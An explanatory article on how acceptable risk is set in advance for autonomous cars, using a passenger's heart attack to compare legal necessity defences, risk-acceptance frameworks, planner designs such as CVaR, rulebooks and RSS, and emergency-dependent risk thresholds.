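# Setting acceptable risk for autonomous systems in advance, and what happens in a medical emergency

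## What is the problem with deciding acceptable risk in advance?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, makes decisions without a person controlling it at the time. Someone, usually the company that builds or runs the system, therefore has to decide in advance how much risk it should accept. But the right amount of risk often depends on facts that nobody has when engineers write the software.

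Suppose a woman is riding in a driverless car when her chest starts to hurt. The pain spreads to her arm and she breaks into a sweat, both common signs of a heart attack. The nearest hospital is six miles away, the speed limit is 40 mph, and the road is dry and almost empty. She tells the car, which changes its destination to the hospital and drives there at 40 mph. The trip takes nine minutes, but it would take six at 60 mph.

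If her husband were driving, he would probably speed up. Heart muscle dies while its blood supply is blocked, so minutes may matter. The road is clear, so the extra danger to other people looks small. The council set the 40 mph limit with ordinary traffic in mind. But he would also be frightened and might misjudge the road, the illness or both.

In everyday talk, a "risk" can be a bad event, its cause or its chance of happening. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, uses the stricter sense from formal risk analysis, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one expected death. A **risk threshold** is the level of possible harm above which a system will not take an action. For this car, the risk of driving at 60 mph on a 40 mph road is above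 the threshold. A threshold reflects somebody's **risk attitude**, which is how much gain an agent will give up to avoid, or to take, a chance of a bad outcome. A person who accepts a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 gives up $10 on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing. **Context** is the facts of the situation that change what risk is worth taking, here the heart attack and the empty road. A **refusal** is when the system declines, stops or stays within a limit although someone asks or needs it to do more. A car that keeps driving at 40 mph is refusing in this sense.

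Four parties have a stake in the threshold. The developer designs and builds the car. The operator, such as a robotaxi company, runs it and may also be the developer. The user is the passenger. A bystander is anyone exposed to the car's risk without having chosen to use the car, such as a cyclist at the next junction. At 60 mph, the passenger saves the three minutes, but the cyclist bears part of the added risk. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that developers must explicitly justify any such transfer of risk, even where the total risk falls.

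### The room that human rules leave

Speeding in Britain is an offence of strict liability, so the prosecution need not prove that the driver meant to break the limit. Motor Defence Lawyers' *Speeding in an Emergency* explains that a driver in a life-threatening emergency can still raise the defence of necessity, which leads to an acquittal if it succeeds. The driver can instead plead "special reasons", which means admitting the offence and asking the court to reduce the penalty.

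English courts usually call this kind of necessity "duress of circumstances". The Court of Appeal set out the test in *Regina v Martin (Colin)* (1988). Martin had driven while disqualified because his wife threatened to kill herself unless he drove her son, who had overslept, to work. The court allowed his appeal because the trial judge had not let him raise the defence. It held that a jury should ask whether the accused acted because he reasonably believed that death or serious injury would otherwise follow, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have done the same. As an example, Mr Justice Simon Brown imagined a disqualified driver whose wife has a heart attack in remote countryside and who must get her to hospital at once, which is very nearly the driverless car's situation except that a human is driving.

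The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, also gives an older definition. The accused must have acted only to avoid a grave harm that he could not otherwise avoid, done no more than was reasonably necessary, and caused no harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. This also sets a risk threshold, but the threshold depends on what is at stake.

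The defence is narrow, though. In the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ubhi* (2003), a student who had been drinking drove his sister towards hospital after she fell in a bathroom and struggled to breathe. A friend had told him he could not get an ambulance. The hospital sent her home within an hour with advice and painkillers. The magistrates accepted that Ubhi believed there was an emergency and found special reasons not to disqualify him. The High Court quashed their decision because they had not considered what a reasonable person would have done, or whether such a person would have looked harder for another way. The judge repeated an earlier warning that a drunk driver is a danger to the public "which no private crisis can lightly excuse".

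Courts elsewhere also consider whether the driver had alternatives. In *People v. Morris* (1987), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California refused the necessity defence to a motorcyclist who had raced home because he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage. She was not on the motorcycle, and he could have telephoned for help. The judges added, though not as part of their ruling, that a driver with a medical emergency on board should be able to plead necessity.

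Illinois writes the comparison of risks into its statute, which requires the accused to have reasonably believed that the conduct would avoid an injury greater than the one it might cause. In *The People of the State of Illinois v. Lavon K. Young* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2016), a 16-year-old on a learner's permit had driven at 102 mph in a 55 mph zone while his 11-year-old cousin had an asthma attack in the back. The inhaler was at home, about 15 minutes away, and he did not know that there was a hospital within two miles. The jury convicted him, and the appeal court upheld the verdict by two to one, noting that he had never mentioned the attack to the officer who stopped him. The dissenting judge thought that the trial court had wrongly kept evidence from the jury, and objected that the majority's reasons came from "adults far removed from the situation".

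Some courts will not consider a defence of necessity. According to the road-safety site DriveSmartBC, a judge in British Columbia held that speeding was an offence of absolute liability, so a doctor could not plead necessity. But in another ruling from the province, which appears in DriveSmartBC's *CASE LAW*, the court accepted the plea from a driver who could not have slowed down safely.

Most emergency drives probably never get that far, because police and prosecutors have discretion too. An officer can give a warning instead of a ticket, and Autoblog (2010) quoted one who had escorted doctors to hospital, though without running red lights. In remarks reproduced by the law firm Lewis Nedas, Keir Starmer, then head of the Crown Prosecution Service, said that prosecuting a driver who responded to an emergency with proper care was very unlikely to be in the public interest.

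Aviation law explicitly gives pilots discretion in advance. Under the US rule 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must then send a written report if the regulator asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new one. The regulators settled who decides in an emergency and who may ask questions afterwards, but did not try to list the emergencies or say how much risk each would justify.

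A driverless car has nobody in the pilot's position. A driver can break a legal speed limit and answer for it afterwards, but a car with that limit written into its control software will not exceed it. A developer who copies the limit into the software therefore leaves out the exception, which depended on the driver's choice to speed and then on the judgment of the officer, the prosecutor and the jury.

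Menon and Alexander describe deciding in advance as a move from extreme time stress to a much calmer setting, where developers choose the machine's responses during design. For that reason, they expect the public to hold an engineer to a higher standard than a panicking driver. The calmer setting is a real advantage, but the developers know nothing about the woman in the back seat, and Goodall points out that they may have programmed the decision years before a crash.

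Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains the "semantic gap". The gap widens in what they call boundary cases, where a human would use some moral judgement and designers are unsure what the right behaviour is. In their example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and can pass only by crossing a solid line. If it stops instead of crossing, the driver behind may run into it.

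The loss is easy to overstate. The courts in *Morris* and *Ubhi* both wanted to know why the driver had not found another way, and a connected car can call an ambulance in seconds. The husband might therefore have trouble defending 60 mph in a town with a good ambulance service, but his case is much stronger on Simon Brown's remote country road. Somebody still has to work out which situation he is in, and a fixed limit is the same in both.

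### Three older ways of deciding what risk is acceptable

Long before anyone built a driverless car, people argued about how safe is safe enough, often over nuclear power. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, proposed to derive the answer from accident statistics. Starr reasoned that if a society has long lived with the deaths a technology causes, that death rate reflects a rough balance of harm and benefit and can serve as a yardstick for something new. Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure to judge nuclear plants. A 2009 summary of Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts and Fears* also describes Starr's hypothesis that people demand stricter standards for risks they have not chosen.

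The natural comparison for a driverless car is human driving, but it is not obvious which trips to compare it with. Ordinary trips suggest a maximum speed at the legal limit, while drives to hospital suggest one somewhere above it. Under Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk, the same trip also involves both kinds, because the cyclist did not choose the car as the passenger did.

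Another approach weighs costs against benefits directly. Goodall cites two values from the US Department of Transportation: $9.4 million for preventing one death, and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. On an errand, the three minutes that the car saves at 60 mph are worth about 67 cents. If they raised the chance of surviving a heart attack by one percentage point (an invented figure), they would be worth $94,000, although the road, the car and the added danger to the cyclist would be the same. Even $94,000 may be too low, because the department uses its value of a life to compare safety improvements that would prevent deaths among people who cannot yet be identified. Goodall observes that most people would not consult that value before rescuing trapped miners, and a visibly ill passenger seems closer to the miners' situation, as a particular person already in danger.

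British safety engineers use a related test, which requires them to make a system's risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, this means asking whether a further reduction would be worth the cost and effort. Menon and Alexander complain that, outside the nuclear industry, much of the guidance offers little help in trading one risk against another. They add that meeting the test separately for each part of a larger system may not give the lowest overall risk. A developer could show that the risk of a crash is as low as reasonably practicable but leave out the risk from the passenger's heart attack, on the ground that it is a matter for the passenger's medical care.

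The remaining approach is to ask the people who would bear the risk, as psychologists do with surveys. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) went further and recommended that the public take a constructive part in the decisions. They argued that people accept options, with all their costs and benefits, so "no single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk for a society. Whether driving at 60 mph is acceptable depends on the alternative, such as arriving three minutes later or waiting for an ambulance.

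They acknowledged that people may have no settled preference on new and complicated questions, and that people's answers can shift with the wording. A survey about cars that break the speed limit might well get a different result from one about cars that will not hurry for a dying passenger. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

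A developer under pressure to ship may use none of these methods and let its engineers choose a limit. Fischhoff and colleagues called this approach professional judgement. They concluded that every method, including this one, favours some interests, so choosing one is a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter".

The ride to hospital raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first, which is largely technical, is whether engineers can encode context, so that a car can tell a heart attack from a panic attack or a passenger who is merely late, and adjust its threshold. Even if they can, the second question is whether the car should then do what a human driver would do, since frightened people can judge an emergency badly. The third is how much extra danger to the cyclist is acceptable to save the passenger three minutes. Somebody must decide this whether or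 not the car copies a human driver, and the developer, the operator, the passenger and the cyclist are unlikely to choose the same figure.

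## How is a judgement about risk written into a machine?

On its way to the hospital, the driverless car has to turn left from a side road onto a busier one. A motorcyclist is coming from the right at 18 metres a second, or about 40 mph. The car needs four seconds to pull out and settle into the lane. Its software predicts that the motorcyclist will reach that spot in seven seconds, give or take a second. If the car lets him pass, it will wait about 20 seconds for another gap.

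A human driver would glance to the right and either go or stay. A developer has to give the car a procedure that it can run many times a second, and somewhere in the procedure a number, a ranking or a set of examples settles how much risk is too much. Engineers have several ways of doing this, and they can give different answers at the same junction. (The figures for the junction are illustrative, here and below.)

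### Limits on gaps and probabilities

The simplest method is a hard limit, such as never exceeding the speed limit or never entering a gap of less than eight seconds. If the gap is seven seconds, the car waits. An inspector can easily check afterwards whether the car kept to the limit. But a hard limit covers only what its author anticipated. This one would let the car enter an eight-second gap on ice but not a seven-second gap in front of a motorcyclist who is slowing down. On a road with no eight-second gaps, the car would never leave the junction. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites it as a reason why any car that drives at all must accept some risk of collision.

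A legislature or council picks the number for speed and the developer copies it, but the developer usually has to pick the number for gaps. Either number can change during a trip only in ways that somebody foresaw, such as when the car passes a sign with a new speed limit.

A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a crash: P(collision) ≤ δ, where δ (delta) is the highest probability the developer will accept. The car first predicts where other road users will be. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that predicts the most likely path for each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The software uses that spread to calculate the probability that a manoeuvre will lead to a collision with that road user, and it rejects the manoeuvre if the probability exceeds δ.

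Suppose the motorcyclist at the junction does not brake, and his arrival time has a standard deviation of one second. He hits the car if he arrives at least three standard deviations early, which has a probability of 0.135%, or about one in 740. The car pulls out if δ is one in 500, but waits if δ is one in 1,000. Both limits would be far too high in practice. A car that took 50 gaps a day, each exactly at the limit of one in 1,000, would crash about every three weeks.

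Whether the car pulls out also depends on how well it predicts. If better sensors cut the standard deviation to 0.8 seconds, the chance of a collision would fall to about one in 11,000, and the car would pull out under either limit. So a regulator who fixed δ would still not know which gaps the car would take.

A chance constraint that limits only the probability of a collision also treats a scraped bumper the same as a dead motorcyclist. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, avoid this by limiting expected harm. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their agent earns rewards for ordinary driving goals and receives a separate risk score, which combines the probability of a collision with its severity for everyone involved. The expected total of these scores must stay below a threshold, η (eta). During training,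 the algorithm raises the penalty on risk when the total exceeds η and lowers it when the total is below η. A person still has to choose η beforehand.

This affects whether the number can change while the vehicle is driving. A planner that checks δ before every manoeuvre can take a new value at any time. A trained agent, however, has learned to drive under one value of η, so a developer would normally have to retrain it to change that value.

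### Putting a price on harm and delay

Limits rule out some manoeuvres but don't determine which of the permitted ones is best. To choose among those, the car needs a way to compare danger with delay.

Public debate about these comparisons has often started from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In the driverless version, a car must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. Goodall thinks such cases are a poor model of driving, though useful for exposing people's intuitions and testing a crash-avoidance strategy at its extremes. They allow only two options, but a real car could also brake and swerve part of the way. Their outcomes are certain, whereas a real car might estimate a 90% probability that it has detected a pedestrian, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a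 98% probability that its blind spot is clear. They also suggest that ethics matters only when a death is unavoidable. A car's position in its lane, its following distance and the room it leaves a pedestrian all divide risk between people, and over enough miles those small differences lead to crashes.

Goodall therefore recommends risk management, in which the car adds up the risks of all the possible bad events for each option. In an example from a Google patent, a large truck blocks a car's view of the traffic light, and the car could move left to see better. Each event's magnitude is multiplied by its probability to give a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the information from a camera's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. Interfering with a planned right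 turn has a penalty of 50, over six times the total for all the other events. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, but a reader can see from a table like this how serious its author considered a delay to be.

The same calculation works at the junction, where the car takes the option with fewer points. Let the worst possible injury count as 10,000 points, and suppose that a collision would count as 1,000 for the passenger, whom the car protects, and 6,000 for the motorcyclist. If the chance of a collision is one in 740, pulling out adds 1.35 points for her and 8.1 for him, a total of 9.45. If each second of delay counts as 0.2 points, a 20-second wait adds 4 and the car waits, but at 0.5 points a second the wait adds 10 and the car pulls out. If the developer keeps delay at 0.2 points a second but counts only the passenger's injuries, the car also pulls out, because doing so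 adds only 1.35 points.

The road, the motorcyclist and the physics are the same in all three cases, so the developer's choice of weights determines whether the motorcyclist faces the risk. Engineering cannot establish which weights are right. Changing them during a trip is technically easy, because the weight on delay is a single variable in the program, but deciding whether illness should raise it is harder.

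Goodall likes the openness of this method, because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and adjust the magnitudes. The method also always produces an action, even if only to hold course, whereas a car with conflicting rules might stop on a fast road.

But adding up everybody's risk can hide who bears it. Another patent Goodall discusses describes a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car because a crash with it would probably do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone's consent. If poorer people tend to own the smaller cars, the rule would also shift risk onto them. Goodall also suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, instead of staying constant as it does in a simple multiplication.

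### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A plain weighted sum is risk-neutral. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million points exactly like the certain loss of one point, which many people do not. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lets a developer build in more caution. It ignores the better outcomes and averages only the worst ones. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, write it for a continuous range of costs as

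CVaR(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v],

where Z is the uncertain cost, E means the average, and v is the cost that only a share α (alpha) of outcomes reach or exceed. At α = 100% this is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, it approaches the worst case.

In a simpler version of the junction, pulling out has 100 equally likely outcomes. In 90, nothing happens. In nine, the motorcyclist has to brake hard, which carries a penalty of 10, and in one there is a collision, which carries a penalty of 100. Waiting always carries a penalty of 3.

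| Share of worst outcomes averaged (α) | Cost of pulling out | Cost of waiting | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 3 | pulls out |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3 | waits |
| 10% | 19 | 3 | waits |
| 1% | 100 | 3 | waits |

At an α of 10%, for example, the calculation covers the collision and the nine cases of hard braking. These ten cases have a total cost of 190, or an average of 19. The car's choice changes when α is about 63%.

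CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it satisfies four conditions. An option that has a lower cost in every outcome must not count as riskier, adding a fixed cost to every outcome must raise the risk by exactly that cost, multiplying every cost by a positive factor must multiply the risk by the same factor, and two gambles together must not be riskier than the sum of their separate risks. Singh and colleagues use a theorem about coherent risk measures that gives α a second meaning. Averaging the worst 10% is equivalent to assuming that any outcome could be up to ten times as likely as the software estimates, and then taking the most pessimistic case. In the example, the chance of a collision would rise from 1% to 10% and the chance of hard braking from 9% to 90%, which again gives 19. A developer might therefore choose a small α because people dislike disasters, or because the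 car's probability estimates are unreliable.

This is the most direct way to write a risk attitude into a machine, because a single number, α, sets it separately from the value of an injury or a minute. The developer normally picks α and can make it adjustable. But α doesn't determine whose harm is counted. A car could be extremely cautious about its passenger's worst outcomes and leave the motorcyclist's out of the calculation.

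### Ranking the rules

Some people object to any exchange rate between a motorcyclist's injuries and a passenger's time, and ranked rules avoid setting one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a possible course of events would violate it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook puts the rules in order of priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

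A small rulebook for the junction might put avoiding collisions first, leaving the motorcyclist enough room second and making progress third. If the car pulls out, he will be about 54 metres behind it once it has settled into the lane. If the second rule requires 60 metres, pulling out would violate it by six metres, so the car waits. It would wait even if the next gap were an hour away, because no amount of delay can outweigh a higher rule. If the rule requires 50 metres, pulling out violates nothing, and the car goes because the third rule favours progress. With ranked rules, nobody has to decide how much delay would justify breaking a higher rule, but somebody still has to decide whether to require 50 metres or 60.

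Censi and colleagues expect rules to conflict, so they score how badly a car breaks a rule. In their example of a 45 km/h speed limit, a simple version of the rule scores 0 below the limit and 1 above it, so a car that has to exceed the limit slightly incurs no further penalty for exceeding it by a lot. They prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. The car then keeps the violation as brief, or as small, as the higher-priority rules allow.

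Ranking the things a car should avoid can have unpleasant effects. Goodall describes a proposed system that ranks avoiding pedestrians and cyclists above avoiding vehicles, and avoiding vehicles above avoiding objects. A car following this ranking might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle altogether, even when braking would have led to only a gentle bump. Scoring the severity of collisions reduces this problem but does not settle which collisions matter most.

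In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing how a test car's planner ranked collisions changed which collision it chose. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two simulated vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop with the braking the researchers allowed. When every collision counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault counted as worse than those somebody else caused, the planner stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact with a vehicle that was coming the wrong way, because the car would not be to blame.

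NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered almost every other priority open to discussion. Although they were engineers, they thought the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set by national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers. The order of the rules stays fixed during a trip, but the rule that governs the car's behaviour can change from moment to moment as different rules come into conflict.

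### Defining a safe distance by who would be at fault

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, built a model around fault in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that anyone could demonstrate safety by counting miles. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour of driving, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

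Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety, does not promise that a car will never crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. It promises that the car will never cause a crash. The model turns the legal duty of care into five common-sense rules, among them not cutting in recklessly and treating right of way as something that others give and nobody takes. It then derives minimum distances from them. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum is

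d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula describes a bad case. The front vehicle brakes as hard as B. The rear driver takes a time ρ (rho) to respond, during which he may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the gap is at least d, he stops in time.

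A car without priority may join a main road as long as the traffic on it can still stop in time. At the junction, the motorcyclist becomes the vehicle behind, travelling at 18 metres per second. Suppose the car has reached 8 metres per second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the motorcyclist responds within one second and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before he does. If the model assumes that he will then brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 65 metres. He will have only 54 metres, so the car must wait. If the model assumes that he will brake at 6 metres per second squared, the minimum falls to 48 metres and the car may go.

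The choice between going and waiting depends on an assumption about how hard another driver will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very cautious setting covers more of what drivers might do, but in the extreme a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry roads and ice. The formula can therefore adapt to the weather during a trip, but it has no term for the passenger's condition or the severity of the crash.

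The model's great attraction is that it allows proofs of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if every road user keeps to the model's assumptions and responds properly to danger, there will be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to verify the part about vehicles travelling one behind the other. A proof of this kind cannot establish that a real motorcyclist will brake at 6 metres per second squared. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the model into a formal logic of obligation and permission, points out that the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

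### Learning the threshold from drivers

If society's standard is already visible in how people drive, a developer could try to copy it. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what penalties on different outcomes would explain people's behaviour. Most versions assume that people minimise their average penalty. Singh and colleagues, extending 2017 work by Majumdar and colleagues, also infer how heavily a person weighs bad outcomes.

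They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Using about a minute of driving per person, the method identified styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted what people did better than a model of a risk-neutral driver, especially where a collision was a real possibility.

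At the crude junction in the table above, a driver who faces those costs and waits reveals an α below about 63%, and observing more junctions would narrow the range. But the method relies on a guess about the costs the driver assigned to a delay or a crash, and several combinations of costs and caution can explain the same choice. Ten people in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, may also behave differently from drivers on a real road.

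In a driving model trained end to end, a single network learns to turn camera images and other sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, largely from recordings of people driving. It pulls out when its training has made that the likely response to what its sensors detect. Such a model may contain no δ, penalty for delay or α that anyone could look up, so an engineer can find its threshold only by testing it on many gaps and noting which ones it takes. The developer still sets the threshold indirectly, by choosing which drivers the model learns from and which recordings to leave out. The threshold can shift during a trip if the situation changes in a way that the training data covered, but a recording of a junction seldom shows why the driver was in a hurry.

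### A planner that combines several methods

Real systems can mix these approaches, as the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does. It repeats four steps continuously during the drive.

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates, for each path, the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path is fully valid if the car can physically follow it, it leads to no predicted collision and its risk stays below a "maximum acceptable risk".
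3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best category available. For valid paths, the cost covers risk, comfort and progress.
4. It follows the cheapest path.

If every path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the car takes the one with the lowest risk cost and ignores comfort and progress until a valid path appears.

To calculate risk, the planner scores harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that was hit. They used separate models for people inside vehicles and people without protection, and deliberately left out age and gender. Mass has a large effect. If a 1,500 kg car hits a motorcycle that weighs 250 kg with its rider, the motorcycle's speed changes by about 86% of the closing speed and the car's by about 14%.

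The cost of risk combines four principles. The first term is the average risk to everybody, which reflects the utilitarian aim of reducing total risk. The second is the average difference between people's risks, which penalises inequality. The third is based only on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. A discount for responsibility then gives less weight to the risks of people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, but never reduces that weight to zero. At the junction, using the same points as before, the first term would be the average of the passenger's 1.35 and the motorcyclist's 8.1, the second would be the difference of 6.75, and the third would be based on the motorcyclist's possible injury of 6,000, regardless of the odds.

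Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with its principles weighted equally, through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish planner did, while people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks. The results for harm in the simulated crashes were less conclusive. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The test left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

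The planner makes the ethical choices explicit, but Geisslinger and colleagues left both the weights and the maximum risk open and said that a social consensus should determine them. The Munich group has since tried to set the weights using an online experiment in which people chose between pairs of risks to two strangers. Across the 247 usable responses, the average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality, though individuals disagreed widely. Most respondents were young men, and Germans were heavily over-represented, so the averages are hardly a social consensus.

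*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) made a first attempt to set a figure for the maximum by comparing driverless cars with other ways of travelling. In another 2,000 simulations, stricter maximums reduced the risks that the planner took, which confirms that the setting works but doesn't show what the maximum should be.

The planner also drew criticism. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) responded to it in the journal that had published it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from the debate that some of the planner's principles had lost their original context and could directly oppose each other. The paper also objects that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point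 of view. A driver with the car in his blind spot can predict its movements with much less certainty than the car can predict his, so the same manoeuvre can be riskier from his side.

Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk, the risk as other road users would estimate it, or the average of the two. In one of their 683 simulated scenarios, the car had to turn left at a T-junction. When the planner minimised only the car's own risk, the car turned before another vehicle arrived. With either of the other settings, it stopped and let the vehicle pass. In another scenario, the car had to merge between moving vehicles. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behaviour well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not.

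Across all the scenarios, using the average risk instead of the car's own cut the risk cost to each other road user by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%. Considering only the risk to other people gave the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. The other vehicles again did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set by hand how uncertain their drivers were, because models of how other people predict a driverless car's behaviour are still at an early stage.

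## Can one threshold fit both an errand and an emergency?

Whichever method a developer uses, somebody has to supply a figure for the most risk that the car may take. One way to find it is to ask what the risk buys. On the way to hospital, driving at 60 mph instead of 40 buys three minutes, provided that traffic lights do not use them up. Suppose that the higher speed adds a probability Δp (delta p) that somebody dies in a crash. Suppose also that arriving three minutes sooner raises the patient's chance of survival by Δs, and that the emergency is real with probability q. On average, speeding then causes Δp deaths per trip and prevents q × Δs, so it lowers expected deaths only if

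Δp < q × Δs.

This condition treats the cyclist's death and the passenger's as equally bad, which not everyone would accept. It is still useful because it separates Δp, which depends on the car, the road and the traffic, from q × Δs, which depends on who the passenger is and what is wrong with her. Engineers can study Δp in advance, but a single limit on it can suit every trip only if q × Δs is about the same on all of them.

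### What three minutes are worth

q × Δs varies widely and is highest in a cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed cardiac arrest with a heart rhythm that an electric shock could correct. About half survived to leave hospital. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of survival. At that rate, a three-minute delay would cut a 50% chance of survival to about 41.5%. Only about 10% to 40% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital have such a rhythm, so the average gain is smaller for a passenger who is known only to have collapsed.

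The woman in the car is more likely to be having a heart attack. A blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, but the heart usually keeps beating, so a minute matters much less. *Impact of Total Ischemic Time on Clinical Outcomes* cites De Luca and colleagues' finding that each 30-minute delay in reopening the artery raises the risk of dying within a year by 7.5%. If the effect grows evenly with time, three minutes raise that risk by 0.75%. In a large German study, *Time to coronary angiography and revascularization in 575,247 patients with STEMI*, between 9% and 10% of patients died in hospital. If the starting risk is 9.5%, three minutes change the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points, or one in 1,400. The German figures also suggest that delay has a small effect. Among patients whose journey and wait for an X-ray of the arteries took no more than the recommended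 120 minutes, 9.3% died, compared with 9.8% of those who took longer.

A broken arm hardly ever kills, so we can assume the gain is one life in a million. People accept some risk to save time on errands, although errands save no lives and the condition alone would forbid any extra risk. Three minutes saved on an errand are worth 67 cents. Dividing that by the $9.4 million the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of preventing a death gives an acceptable added risk of one in 14 million.

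In the table, q is one half for all three medical trips. That value and the broken-arm figure are invented, and the other figures are rough.

| Trip | Gain in survival from three minutes (Δs) | Highest acceptable added risk of a death (Δp) |
|---|---|---|
| Errand | none, but 67 cents' worth of time | 1 in 14 million |
| Broken arm | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Heart attack | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,800 |
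| Cardiac arrest, shockable rhythm | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 |

The limit for the arrest is about 600,000 times the limit for the errand. A compromise halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, about one in 18,000, would be too lax for the errand and too strict for the arrest, each by a factor of nearly 800.

If a fatal accident happens about once in a million hours of driving, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated for human drivers, nine minutes at 40 mph carry a risk of about one in 6.7 million. *Drivers' behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera* uses a common rule called the Power Model, under which fatal and serious crashes increase with the cube of speed. By that rule, driving at 60 mph is about 3.4 times as dangerous as driving at 40, so speeding adds a risk Δp of about one in 2.8 million. That is five times the limit for the errand, just under the limit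 for the broken arm, and a thousandth of the limit for the heart attack. The result for the errand is unsurprising because, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out, an urban speed limit already balances risk against the flow of traffic.

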